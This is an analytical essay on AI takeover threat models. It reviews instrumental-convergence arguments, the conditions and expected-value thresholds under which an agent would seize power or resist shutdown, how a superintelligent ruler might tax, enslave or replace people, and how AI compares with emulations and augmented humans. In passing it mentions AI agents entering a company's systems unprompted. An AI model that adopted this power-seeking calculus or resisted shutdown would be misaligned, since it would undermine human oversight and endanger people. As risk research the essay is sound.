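Several researchers have tried to prove that gaining power helps an agent achieve most goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known theorem in 2021. It is about an agent that moves between states and gets a reward in each. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave. The theorem concerns which first move would be best under most of the possible ways to shuffle the rewards among the states.

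As a simplified example, suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on and then choose any of nine other outcomes. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, there is a 90% chance that it will prefer to stay on. It doesn't need to value survival for its own sake, because it can reach nine of the ten possible favourites only by staying on.

Thorstad replies with a case he calls Dreamland. The designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. If there are 1,000 of these states and still nine outcomes outside the network, the same counting implies that the agent will choose to count sheep about 99% of the time. If that is right, the danger is easy to remove. But the prediction may be absurd, because a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting states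 are much the same. In that case, counting states was never a good way to predict what the agent would do.

He also doubts that anyone is likely to build agents with the shuffled goals. There are more ways for a man to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but this doesn't make him likely to harm her. Similarly, most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, yet factories build cars every day. The number of possible goals that favor takeover matters only if developers have little control over which goals an agent gets.

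The theorem's conclusion is also about avoiding shutdown, which is much less than taking over. An agent could resist shutdown so that it could keep helping people.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* defends part of the original idea with a more general model. In this model, an agent is more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes or make them more likely. If a position gives an agent more power in every respect, almost any agent with preferences will choose it and accept at least a small risk to reach it. But most real choices increase some abilities at the expense of others.

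The model includes a choice of this kind, here with ten possible outcomes. The agent can rule out one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely, or it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that is easy to please, and dislikes only one outcome, should rule that one out, because the other option would leave an 8% chance of it. An agent that is hard to please, and likes only one outcome, should make that one more likely, because this gives it a 25% chance of success instead of 11%. Unless we know which kind of agent it is, we can't rank the two options by power in a way that predicts its choice.

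Near-absolute power removes this difficulty. An agent that can bring about almost anything can bring about whatever it likes best, so nearly every agent would want such power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* concludes that it would tempt most agents unless their prospects without it were already very good or they would lose a great deal by seizing it. The argument from convergence is therefore strongest for an agent able to take over the world, because that agent has such power within reach.

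Gallow comes to a more sceptical conclusion in *Instrumental Divergence*. He finds that even an agent with randomly chosen desires would lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping the desires it has. It would also tend to keep its options open, but according to Thorstad, Gallow argues that disempowering people might close options off, since it could leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. One critic replies that Gallow's models leave out the most important factor, the chance to get into a better position now and pursue the goal later. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If so, an agent might not mind retraining, and it would have one less reason to escape from its owner.

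We know a little about how developers train agents, but most of this debate assumes that we know nothing about an agent's goals. The formal results are therefore more useful for identifying what could tempt an agent to take over than for estimating how many agents would do so.

### What an agent needs before it would try

A deliberate, rational takeover attempt requires a certain kind of agent, with a certain kind of goal, that judges the attempt worthwhile.

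| Condition | What it means | An agent that fails it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | The agent makes plans, acts on them and sticks to them | Someone who resolves to go to the gym every day and doesn't |
| A wide search | Its search for plans includes taking over | An assistant that considers only the usual ways to do its task |
| Goals about results | It cares about what happens in the world | An agent that cares only about following certain rules |
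| A long enough horizon | It cares about results that come after a takeover | An agent that has five minutes to fetch coffee |
| Favourable incentives | It prefers trying to its best peaceful option | An agent that already has nearly all it wants |

Companies have commercial reasons to build agents that meet most of these conditions. An agent that can run a business has to plan, persist and care about results, and if it is clever enough, it will notice that power would help it get those results.

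The argument that such an agent would have long-term goals is weaker. A company may want an agent to maximise profit over the next year, but this gives the agent no reason to care about the next million years. A takeover that needed five years of preparation would be useless to an agent that cared only about the next year's profit.

An agent's incentive to take over depends on five things: how much it would value the world after a takeover, how much it objects to what it would have to do to take over, how good its best peaceful option is, how likely the attempt is to succeed, and how bad failure would be. Many arguments for expecting a takeover assume an agent so powerful that it could succeed easily and in many ways. For such an agent, the chance of failure and how bad it would be hardly matter. Its objections also matter less, because it can look for a plan it doesn't object to. For example,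 an agent trained never to lie might find a plan that involves nothing it counts as a lie.

If the agent could take over in only a few ways, such as by breaking into data centres, a fairly crude aversion to breaking into computers might be enough to stop it. The agent also has to weigh what it would lose by failing. Imperfect training could therefore restrain an agent whose success was doubtful but not one that was sure to win.

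### Why the strong might prefer to trade

Sceptics argue that even an agent able to take over would usually do better by trading within a system of law. War destroys things that both sides could have used, and the agent might lose. If people were too weak to threaten it, it would also gain little by defeating them. For example, a cat food company that stopped making cat food and tried to conquer the world would probably lose its customers to a competitor that was trying out new flavours, and the police and army would stop its attempt.

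The cat food company is a poor comparison for a single agent that is far ahead, because the company faces competitors and a government stronger than itself. But the argument about waste still applies to such an agent. If fighting destroys part of the prize, some division of the undamaged whole should leave both sides better off than a war would. The agent might fight anyway, for three reasons.

The agent may lose very little in a war compared with what it could gain by taking over. If a war on Earth set its plans back by 50 years, the delay would hardly matter to an agent that expected to spend millions of years building things across the solar system, though a delay that long would be a disaster for a person.

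People may also be a threat to the agent even if they could not beat it themselves, because as long as they have chips and researchers, they can build another AI with different goals. The agent might therefore want to control what people can build, even if it wanted nothing they owned.

An agent whose advantage is temporary may have to use it quickly, before rivals catch up or people learn to build equally capable systems that obey them. Rendall and colleagues note that scholars since Thucydides have seen uneven growth and the resulting shifts of power as a cause of war between states. They add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two sides could both go to war expecting to win. A peaceful bargain that transferred a lot of power within a few years would be hard to arrange, and the agent might expect a government to tax or confiscate its gains later. Salib and Goldstein's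 proposal for AI rights is partly an attempt to make such bargains credible.

### When seizing power is worth the risk

The choice between seizing power and accepting a compromise can be put as a simple illustration. Suppose an attempt at a takeover succeeds with probability p. Success gives the agent 0.9 of everything, because the fighting destroys a tenth, and failure gives it nothing. A compromise would give it a share s for certain. The agent seizes power if:

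p × (value of 0.9) > value of s

The result depends on how much the agent values additional resources. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible may value twice the resources twice as much. An agent that gains less from each addition might value resources by their square root, so that four times as much is worth twice as much. A third agent might value resources in proportion to their amount until it has 1% of everything, and then be satisfied. The table gives the chance of success above which each agent would seize power.

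| Share from compromise | Value proportional to resources | Value as the square root | Satisfied with 1% of everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.58 | Never |
| 0.001 | 0.0011 | 0.033 | 0.10 |

If a compromise offers the agent little enough, trying to take over is worthwhile even at very poor odds. An agent that values resources in proportion to their amount, and expects a thousandth of everything from the compromise, would try if its chance of success were slightly better than one in 900. If it values each additional resource less than the last, the threshold rises, but only to about one in 30. Offering the agent 30% of everything would raise the threshold much more, although people might reasonably refuse to give a machine so much.

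The agent in the last column has no motive to take over if it is sure of getting its 1% peacefully, because a takeover could only put that 1% at risk. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that people will break the agreement and leave it with nothing, it does better by seizing power whenever its chance of success is above 90%. In an extreme example from Bostrom, an AI told to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists, even though the task needs hardly any resources. Modest goals are therefore safest in an agent that also accepts a little uncertainty about achieving them.

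Fear of failure can matter as much as modest goals. Suppose an agent values resources in proportion to their amount, and failure would be as bad for it as owning everything would be good. It then needs a chance of success above 53% to reject a share of 0.001, and above 68% to reject a share of 0.3. It isn't clear what could make failure that bad for a machine. Deletion would leave a paperclip maximiser with no paperclips, but the illustration already counts that outcome as zero.

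The answer also depends on timing. An agent might be offered a 0.3 share of resources, value resources in proportion to their amount, and have a 60% chance of taking over this year. It should act now if it expects that chance to fall to 20% next year, but wait if it expects the chance to rise to 95%.

### What a superintelligent ruler would do with people

The illustration treats a takeover as a single grab, but a ruler can also take a little every year. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies economic theories of bandits and autocrats to a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare. It wants to make paperclips, which requires zinc that people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson first assumes that people are in a strong position, then weakens that position step by step.

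| Situation | What restrains the agent | When the restraint works | Result for people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A government can punish it | Fines, or limits on electricity and computing | When punishing a theft costs people less than letting it pass | They sell their zinc at the market price |
| It is too strong to punish, but has equally strong rivals | People can move to a rival's territory | When it values future income enough | They lose some zinc regularly |
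| It has no rivals and people can't leave | Robbed people will produce less | When it values future income enough | It taxes them permanently |
| It has only one chance to take anything | People can refuse to produce more than they need | When it is patient enough to pay in advance | They trade, or it ignores them and they live at subsistence level |

In the third situation, let S be what the agent gets by taking everything now, T what it gets by taxing people each year, and s what it gets each year after it has ruined their reason to work. Its patience, d, is the value today of one unit of zinc that it will receive next year. Taxing is better than stealing if:

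d ≥ (S − T) ÷ (S − s)

Suppose S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10. The agent will tax people if it values next year's zinc at least two-thirds as much as this year's. The same condition applies in the second situation, where T is what the agent takes without driving people away and s is what it can still take after they move part of their production elsewhere.

According to Thompson, the worst outcome can happen only if people can't punish the agent, they can't leave, and the agent is short-sighted. He thinks a superintelligence would probably be patient, because software can restore itself from a backup and has no natural lifespan.

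An agent with a decisive advantage over everyone meets the first two conditions almost by definition. Nobody can punish it, and no rival's territory is beyond its reach. Only its patience then protects everyone else, and a long life doesn't guarantee patience. A ruler who expects to lose power next year has little reason to protect next year's harvest, however long he expects to live. An agent whose advantage is temporary would likewise have a reason to take everything at once, as well as to strike quickly.

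Thompson warns that training AIs to care only about the near future could backfire for the same reason. Some researchers hope that such an AI would have no use for power that takes years to gain, and they may be right while the AI is still weak. But if it became powerful anyway, it would have no interest in keeping people productive.

Some of Thompson's better outcomes are still bad. In the third situation, the agent has already taken over and decides only how much to leave its subjects. He accepts that it might enslave people, and argues that it would then give them food, healthcare and education if this made them produce more. Self-interest would discourage cruelty only when the agent gained nothing from it.

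The fourth situation depends on people being able to withhold their work. A government that refused to mine zinc would have a strong bargaining position if the agent could only pay or leave. But an agent that could watch every miner and punish those who stopped working might not need to pay.

### If machines can replace people

In every situation except the first, the agent holds back because it wants something people will produce later. Thompson defends this with the principle of comparative advantage, which explains why a surgeon who types quickly still hires a typist. Even if the agent could mine zinc better than people, its attention might be worth more in designing spacecraft, so it would gain by leaving the mining to them.

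The surgeon's time is limited, but a superintelligence could build more machines and run more copies of itself, so another machine could save it as much time as having people mine the zinc. People also need food, land and energy, and machines could use that land and energy instead. Comparative advantage implies that people could still produce something of value, but not that it would be worth more than what machines could make with the same land and energy. Similarly, humans don't need the work of most wild animals and often want their land.

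Another illustration shows how this affects the role of patience. Let M be what machines would produce each year with the resources that people now use, and K the cost of replacing the people. The agent gains by replacing them if:

(M − T) ÷ (1 − d) > K

The left side is the present value of the extra output, including this year's. Suppose people still yield 40 a year in taxes, machines would yield 50, and replacing the people costs 500. If d is 0.9, the extra output is worth 100, so the agent keeps the people. If d is 0.99, it is worth 1,000, so the agent replaces them. Both agents are patient enough that, in Thompson's model, they would rather tax than steal. But the more patient one is more dangerous, because it is willing to invest in replacing people.

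Thompson briefly considers an agent that needs nothing from people. He says it would have little reason to steal from them but might harm them as a side effect, for instance through pollution, and that they might pay it to do less harm. But if the agent didn't want their work or their goods, they would seem to have nothing to pay with. They might have land or minerals that it wanted, but then it would have a reason to take them.

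The illustration also assumes, like Thompson's model, that the agent cares nothing for people. Keeping them leaves this agent with 10 less a year, a fifth of the 50 it could otherwise produce. If its economy later grew to 10,000 a year, the same loss would be a thousandth of its output, and even a slight wish to have people around might save them. Such an agent might still move them off any land it wanted.

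K would fall as machines took over the jobs that still needed people. An agent could therefore tax people for decades and then replace them, even if its goals and patience stayed the same.

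## Artificial agent or augmented human: comparing the two

A human who took over would probably want other people around, so they would be less likely than a machine to replace everybody. But no living person has anything like the abilities a takeover seems to require. Proposals for raising a person's abilities include choosing embryos, editing genes, connecting brains to computers and copying a brain into software. Only a software copy has an obvious route to the level of a superintelligent machine.

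### Choosing embryos

Fertility clinics often create several embryos for a couple and implant them one at a time. If a genetic test could predict intelligence, the clinic could start with the embryo that scored highest. The expected gain over a random choice is:

expected gain = k × accuracy of the test × spread among siblings

Here k is the expected gap between the best embryo and the average, in standard deviations. It is about 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. According to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) used a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points and found that selecting the best of ten embryos gained 11.5 points. The formula gives the same figure for a perfectly accurate test. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay that favours much stronger methods, gives lower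 estimates.

| Embryos to choose from | Gain with a perfect test (from the formula) | Estimate in *How to Make Superbabies* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.2 points | about 2 points |
| 10 | 11.5 points | about 6 points |
| 100 | 18.8 points | 10.5 points |
| 200 | 20.6 points | 11.5 points |

The gains level off because the hundredth embryo has only a 1% chance of being better than all of the first 99. Sceptics and enthusiasts roughly agree about the size of the effect. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* also estimates a gain of 6 points from ten embryos. It reports that when a person takes an IQ test twice, 30 days apart, the scores differ by 8 points on average.

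Parents can already choose embryos by genetic scores for several traits, and the first child selected this way was born in 2020, according to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*. But patients typically have only about five embryos, and some are lost in storage or fail to implant. With the genetic predictors of 2016, the realistic gain was less than one IQ point. Predictors have improved, but even a perfect one would leave the child well within the normal human range.

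Repeating the selection could raise IQ much more. In iterated embryo selection, laboratory workers would pick the best embryos, turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs, and cross these to make new embryos. If each round took six months and added 11.5 points, ten rounds would add 115 points in five years. The real total would probably be smaller because each round uses up some of the genetic variation. An IQ of 215 would be almost eight standard deviations above average. On a bell curve, we would expect nobody that intelligent among the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived, so no one knows what the number would mean or whether the person would be healthy.

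The EA Forum entry *Iterated embryo selection* says the method's main technical obstacle is making sperm and eggs from stem cells. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that the method would cost very roughly $1 million to $100 million and says it may be decades away. Once the embryos existed, developers could spread the cost over many children. This makes a group of exceptional people more likely than a lone exceptional person, and members of the group could restrain one another.

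### Editing genes and connecting brains to computers

Editing an embryo's DNA would avoid the need for many embryos, but it requires knowing which genetic variants cause differences in intelligence. A test can make good predictions from variants that are only near the causal ones, whereas editing has to change the causal variants themselves. Hundreds or thousands of variants each have a small effect, so each edit would add little, and it might damage the cell.

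Present treatments are much simpler. In 2025, doctors at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing therapy made for his own mutation, to correct one error in one gene in his liver. Raising an adult's intelligence might mean changing many genes in billions of brain cells that have already formed their connections. Writing a complete genome from scratch would give much more freedom, but *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that it would cost about $1 billion and take decades.

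*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* discusses a more general obstacle called Algernon's law. If evolution could have made a change to the brain and didn't, the change would probably have had some drawback for survival or reproduction. The law doesn't rule out improvements whose drawbacks no longer matter. For example, a brain that burned much more energy would have been a liability when food was scarce, but a modern adult could eat more.

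Brain interfaces have mainly helped people recover lost abilities. People with paralysis have used implants to move a cursor or produce speech. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom doubts that an implant would do as much for a healthy person. The eyes already send the brain nearly ten million bits a second, and making sense of those bits is harder than receiving them. An implant could connect someone to a powerful computer, but the computer would do most of the extra thinking. That person would resemble the commander of an obedient machine, and an enemy could cut the connection.

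### How fast and how large a living brain could be

A brain can't grow indefinitely and still work as a single mind, because its parts have to exchange signals. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces Bostrom's calculation. Suppose any two parts of a brain must be able to send a signal and get one back within ten milliseconds. If the brain is a sphere, its largest possible volume is:

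largest volume = (π ÷ 6) × (signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2)³

Nerve signals travel at no more than 120 metres a second, so a biological brain can be at most 0.6 metres across if signals are to cross it within 5 milliseconds. Its volume would then be at most about 0.11 cubic metres, roughly 80 times that of a human brain. An electronic mind with the same delay could be as large as a dwarf planet.

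This leaves some room for growth, but the body would limit it much sooner. At 20 watts per brain, 80 brains' worth of tissue would need 1,600 watts, or about 33,000 kilocalories of food a day. The head would also have to fit on a human body, unless surgeons kept the brain in a tank.

Speed is a harder limit. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at around two billion cycles a second. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on Yudkowsky and Soares's book site, uses a similar comparison to estimate that a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. It assumes that transistors are ten million times faster than neurons and that each neural signal takes 1,000 transistor steps, one after another. The estimate concerns what physics allows, and a real system might be much slower because it also has to move data between chips.

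Better genes might help a person notice more and make fewer mistakes, but a living brain would still think at about the same speed. A biological person who could match a superintelligent machine is therefore mostly a thought experiment.

### The candidates with ability held equal

The table compares three agents, assumed to be equally good at any single task. They differ in how many tasks they can do at once, who can stop them and how long they last.

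| | Artificial system | Emulation | Augmented human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying | Runs as many copies as its chips allow | The same, and every copy remembers being the original person | A clone starts as a baby, with none of the original's memories |
| Ownership | Its maker owns it | Unsettled, but existing law might make it property | Nobody can own the person |
| Goal origin | Training or design | Evolution and upbringing, if the copy is accurate | Evolution and upbringing, if the treatment leaves them intact |
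| Lifespan | No natural limit | No natural limit | Decades, unless medicine improves greatly |
| Dependence on others | Needs people to supply power and chips until machines can do it | The same | Needs other people or machines for anything one person can't do alone |
| Openness to inspection | Engineers can test copies and read every weight, but understand little of what they read | Engineers can test copies and compare them with the original person | Others know the person's past and human nature, but can't rerun the brain |
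| Openness to punishment | Deletion or loss of computing power, if someone can find every copy | The same, plus threats to people it loves | Prison, death or threats to family |

Lifespan affects whether a conquest counts as a takeover, because a takeover has to be irreversible. If a human ruled for forty years and died without an equally capable heir, other people might regain control. To prevent this, the ruler would have to live much longer, train a successor or build a machine that kept the system going. A successor might have different goals, and the machine might need to be a superintelligent agent itself. An artificial ruler could hand power to an exact copy of itself with the same goals.

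An AI's owner can repeatedly run staged tests on it, but nobody can do this with an augmented human. People can instead ask the person's old friends, look at decades of ordinary behaviour and imagine what they themselves would do in that person's position. It isn't obvious which approach gives better evidence. If the augmentation changed the person's character, that past behaviour would be much weaker evidence.

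Punishment mostly matters before a takeover has succeeded. At that stage, a human conspirator risks a long prison sentence, while an AI might risk only the deletion of one copy, so the human has more to lose from a failed attempt. An AI that cared about the state of the world and had other copies running would lose only if the failure set back its goals.

### Emulations as a test case

Emulations help separate the effects of being software from the effects of having human goals. An augmented human and an emulation of that person start with the same goals, so any extra danger from the emulation comes mainly from copying, speed and a longer life. An emulation and an AI on the same chips can both be copied, so the main difference is where their goals came from. People who think an emulation of a decent person would be nearly as dangerous as an AI are therefore worried mostly about the effects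 of being software, while those who think it would be far safer are worried mostly about machine goals.

Emulations complicate the comparison. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book, notes that an emulation might need to be more accurate to keep human values than to do useful work. A company could then sell emulations that were excellent employees but had lost some of the original person's kindness. People would also know less about an emulation's behavior after someone modified it.

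Even an accurate copy could change over time. An emulation that ran at 100 times human speed would experience fifty years in six months. Nobody knows whether a human mind would stay sane, or keep the same goals, over thousands of years of experience.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that the danger depends largely on what researchers develop first. They think emulations would be safer if they arrived sooner, while computers are slower, because their effects would be more gradual. An emulation that runs at half human speed on a very expensive computer gives everyone time to adapt. If the technology arrives when fast chips are plentiful, the first success could produce a huge population of very fast emulations almost at once. They also suggest, with less confidence, scanning brains before scientists fully understand them, because more emulations would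 then exist at the start.

Their other main concern is computer security. Emulation seems comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing power from theft, but if it is easy to steal, an ambitious emulation could spread to machines that its owner doesn't control. Security also determines whether researchers should share the technology, because openness would make emulation safer if computers are secure but might make it more dangerous if they aren't. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively lean towards openness. The attack on Hugging Face is a reason for more caution, because AI agents got into a company's systems without anyone telling them to.

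Emulation is still a long way off. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has somewhat fewer than 100 billion. A wiring diagram also doesn't specify how each cell behaves. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) estimated that if emulation was feasible at all, there was a significant chance it would arrive before 2064. The reasoning in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* implies that each year chips get faster before emulation arrives makes a sudden transition more likely.

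### Whether emulations should come before AI

Bostrom considered whether it would be safer to develop emulations before AI. Emulations might be easier to understand, inherit human values and produce a slower takeoff, but he doubted all three advantages. Engineers could design an AI to be understandable, human nature is not obviously a good template for a ruler, and it isn't clear that the takeoff would be slower.

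Research on emulation might also first produce "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without reproducing a person. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* makes this its main objection. Researchers can't build a complete emulation without first building partial ones, and these would give AI developers dangerous capabilities.

Even if emulations came first, somebody would probably still build an AI later. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, calls emulation an unstable stage, but one that might help with building safe AI. The world would have to survive both transitions:

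total risk = 1 − (1 − risk from emulations) × (1 − later risk from AI)

Suppose building AI first carries a 20% risk of disaster and building emulations first carries a 10% risk. If the emulations' help reduces the later risk from AI to 15%, the total is 23.5%, which is worse than building AI first. The later risk would have to fall below about 11% for building emulations first to be safer. Bostrom thought emulation would probably make the first transition safer but found the effect on the total risk unclear. He expected emulation to look better to someone pessimistic about people learning to control AI by themselves. AI has since advanced so much faster than brain scanning that the choice may no longer exist.

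### Should people become more intelligent before anyone builds AI?

*HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), a blog post on human intelligence amplification, reports that Yudkowsky sees making people more intelligent as one of the main ways to survive superintelligent AI. He hopes smarter people could work out how to align an AI, which he thinks today's researchers can't do in time. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on his book's website, argues that people can't safely give this job to an AI, because an AI that could solve the problem would be clever enough to be dangerous, and nobody would know how to check its answer.

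According to the site's *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, more intelligent humans, by contrast, would come "pre-aligned" in some ways because they share other people's basic motives and can usually explain their reasoning. Supporters add that humanity has much experience raising children. Voters and politicians would have better intuitions about a million Einsteins than about a million AIs. The slower pace would also leave time to decide which way of gaining intelligence was safest.

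*HIA and X-risk part 1* adds a "reversal test", an argument Bostrom has used about human enhancement. Few people think that making humanity less intelligent would reduce the risk of extinction, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the safest. More intelligence would therefore probably reduce the risk.

The reversal test is weaker than it looks. A less intelligent humanity might never have built nuclear weapons or AI, so it isn't obvious that lower intelligence would be more dangerous. Even if the safest level is far above the present one, the levels in between could be more dangerous than the present one, because people might become able to build dangerous things before they became wise enough not to. The test also concerns the intelligence of humanity as a whole, so it is little help in judging what happens when one person becomes far more intelligent than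 everyone else.

In *New Paper* (2013), MIRI was already uncertain about the effect of iterated embryo selection. More intelligent people might be wiser about AI, but they might also build it sooner. MIRI thought building AI was easier to divide among many researchers than making it safe, so more talent could speed up building AI more than making it safe.

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu make a more general objection in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008). Greater intelligence would speed up science, which would give more people access to terrible weapons. Even a few malicious people could then do great harm, because it is much easier to kill large numbers of people than to save them. They conclude that cognitive enhancement without moral enhancement would make the world more dangerous.

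Suppose each person able to build a civilisation-ending weapon has a 1 in 100,000 chance of using it in a given year. With 100 such people, the annual risk is 0.1%. With 100,000, it is about 63%. But if those 100,000 people were equally capable, any one of them would find it very hard to rule the rest. Spreading augmentation widely could therefore make takeover less likely and mass murder more likely, while giving it to one person could do the opposite.

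Critics also ask why anyone who fears superintelligent machines would be comfortable around people with an IQ above 300 and ordinary drives for status. This is a fair challenge if supporters of augmentation want to create a few extremely intelligent people, but a weaker one if they want to make many people moderately more intelligent and observe how they turn out.

The more immediate difficulty is time. *FAQ*, a post about whether reproductive genetics would come too late to matter, raises the objection that if artificial general intelligence arrives within a decade or two, even brilliant children born today would still be in school or just starting work. Children from iterated embryo selection would arrive later still. The plan therefore needs either a treatment for adults or a pause in AI development long enough for a generation to grow up. Some supporters would exempt AI that is only for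 biology from such a pause, since it might speed up the work on human intelligence.

### A worked comparison

All the numbers in this comparison are made up. Suppose an artificial agent and an augmented human each already have a large lead in ability. For each, the chance of a takeover is then the chance of being able to take over multiplied by the chance of trying, which are the last two factors in the chain.

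Suppose the AI has a 0.6 chance of being able to take over and a 0.2 chance of trying if it can. Its chance of takeover is then 0.12. Suppose the augmented human has a 0.2 chance of being able to take over, because one living body can't do the work of millions of copies, and a 0.3 chance of trying if able. The human's chance of takeover is then 0.06, half the AI's, even though the human is more likely to try if able.

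The next table varies one judgement at a time and keeps the other three at their starting values. The ranges are also illustrative, but they roughly reflect how much people disagree.

| Judgement | Starting value | Range | That agent's chance of takeover | When the human becomes more likely to take over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The AI is able | 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.06 to 0.18 | Below 0.3 |
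| The AI tries | 0.2 | 0.02 to 0.9 | 0.012 to 0.54 | Below 0.1 |
| The human is able | 0.2 | 0.02 to 0.5 | 0.006 to 0.15 | Above 0.4 |
| The human tries | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.02 to 0.12 | Above 0.6 |

The chance of takeover is the product of two factors, so doubling either one doubles the result. The judgement that matters most is therefore the one with the widest range of reasonable answers, which here is whether the AI would try. Someone who finds Thorstad's objections convincing might choose a number near the bottom of the range, and someone who agrees with MIRI might choose one near the top. Their estimates for the AI alone would differ by a factor of 45.

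The human's chance of being able to take over matters nearly as much, and it depends on what help the human can get. If the human has to rely on ordinary supporters, 0.2 may even be too high. If the human can command a large workforce of obedient AIs, most of the machine's advantage from copying disappears. The human's chance of being able to take over might then be 0.6, which would raise the overall chance of a human takeover to 0.18, higher than the machine's.

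An emulation gives the same result if it is as able as the AI and as willing as the human. Replacing the augmented human with the emulation triples the chance of takeover, from 0.06 to 0.18, without changing the goals. Replacing the emulation's goals with the AI's then reduces it to 0.12. On these numbers, being software makes the AI more likely than the living human to take over, and its goals make it somewhat less likely. If the AI had a 0.6 chance of trying, its chance of takeover would be 0.36, and its goals would add more to the danger than being software does.

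So far the comparison has assumed that both agents are already far ahead of everyone else. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of getting that far ahead and an augmented human has a 2% chance. The overall chances of takeover become 3.6% and 0.12%, so the AI is 30 times as likely to take over. Even an augmented human with a 60% chance of being able to take over once ahead would have an overall chance of only 0.36%. Someone deciding where to direct safety work today should use these overall chances, while someone facing a particular agent that already has the lead should leave out the chance of getting it.

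None of these figures measures how bad the takeover would be. With the lead granted and the starting values unchanged, the AI is twice as likely to take over, so the human is more dangerous only if human rule is more than twice as likely as AI rule to be disastrous. For example, if AI rule would be disastrous in a quarter of cases and human rule in half, each has a 3% chance of causing a disaster. Davidson suspects that a human ruler would be worse, which could make the human more dangerous overall, but only if the difference in values is large. If AI rule would be disastrous more than half the time, the human could not be more dangerous on these numbers, because the human has at most a 6% chance of causing a disaster.

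"Disastrous" also covers both extinction, which is more likely under an AI, and tyranny, which is more likely under a human. Someone who considers extinction much worse than tyranny should give the AI's disasters more weight. Someone who thinks a tyrant could live forever, and would keep people alive only to make them suffer, might give the human's disasters more weight.
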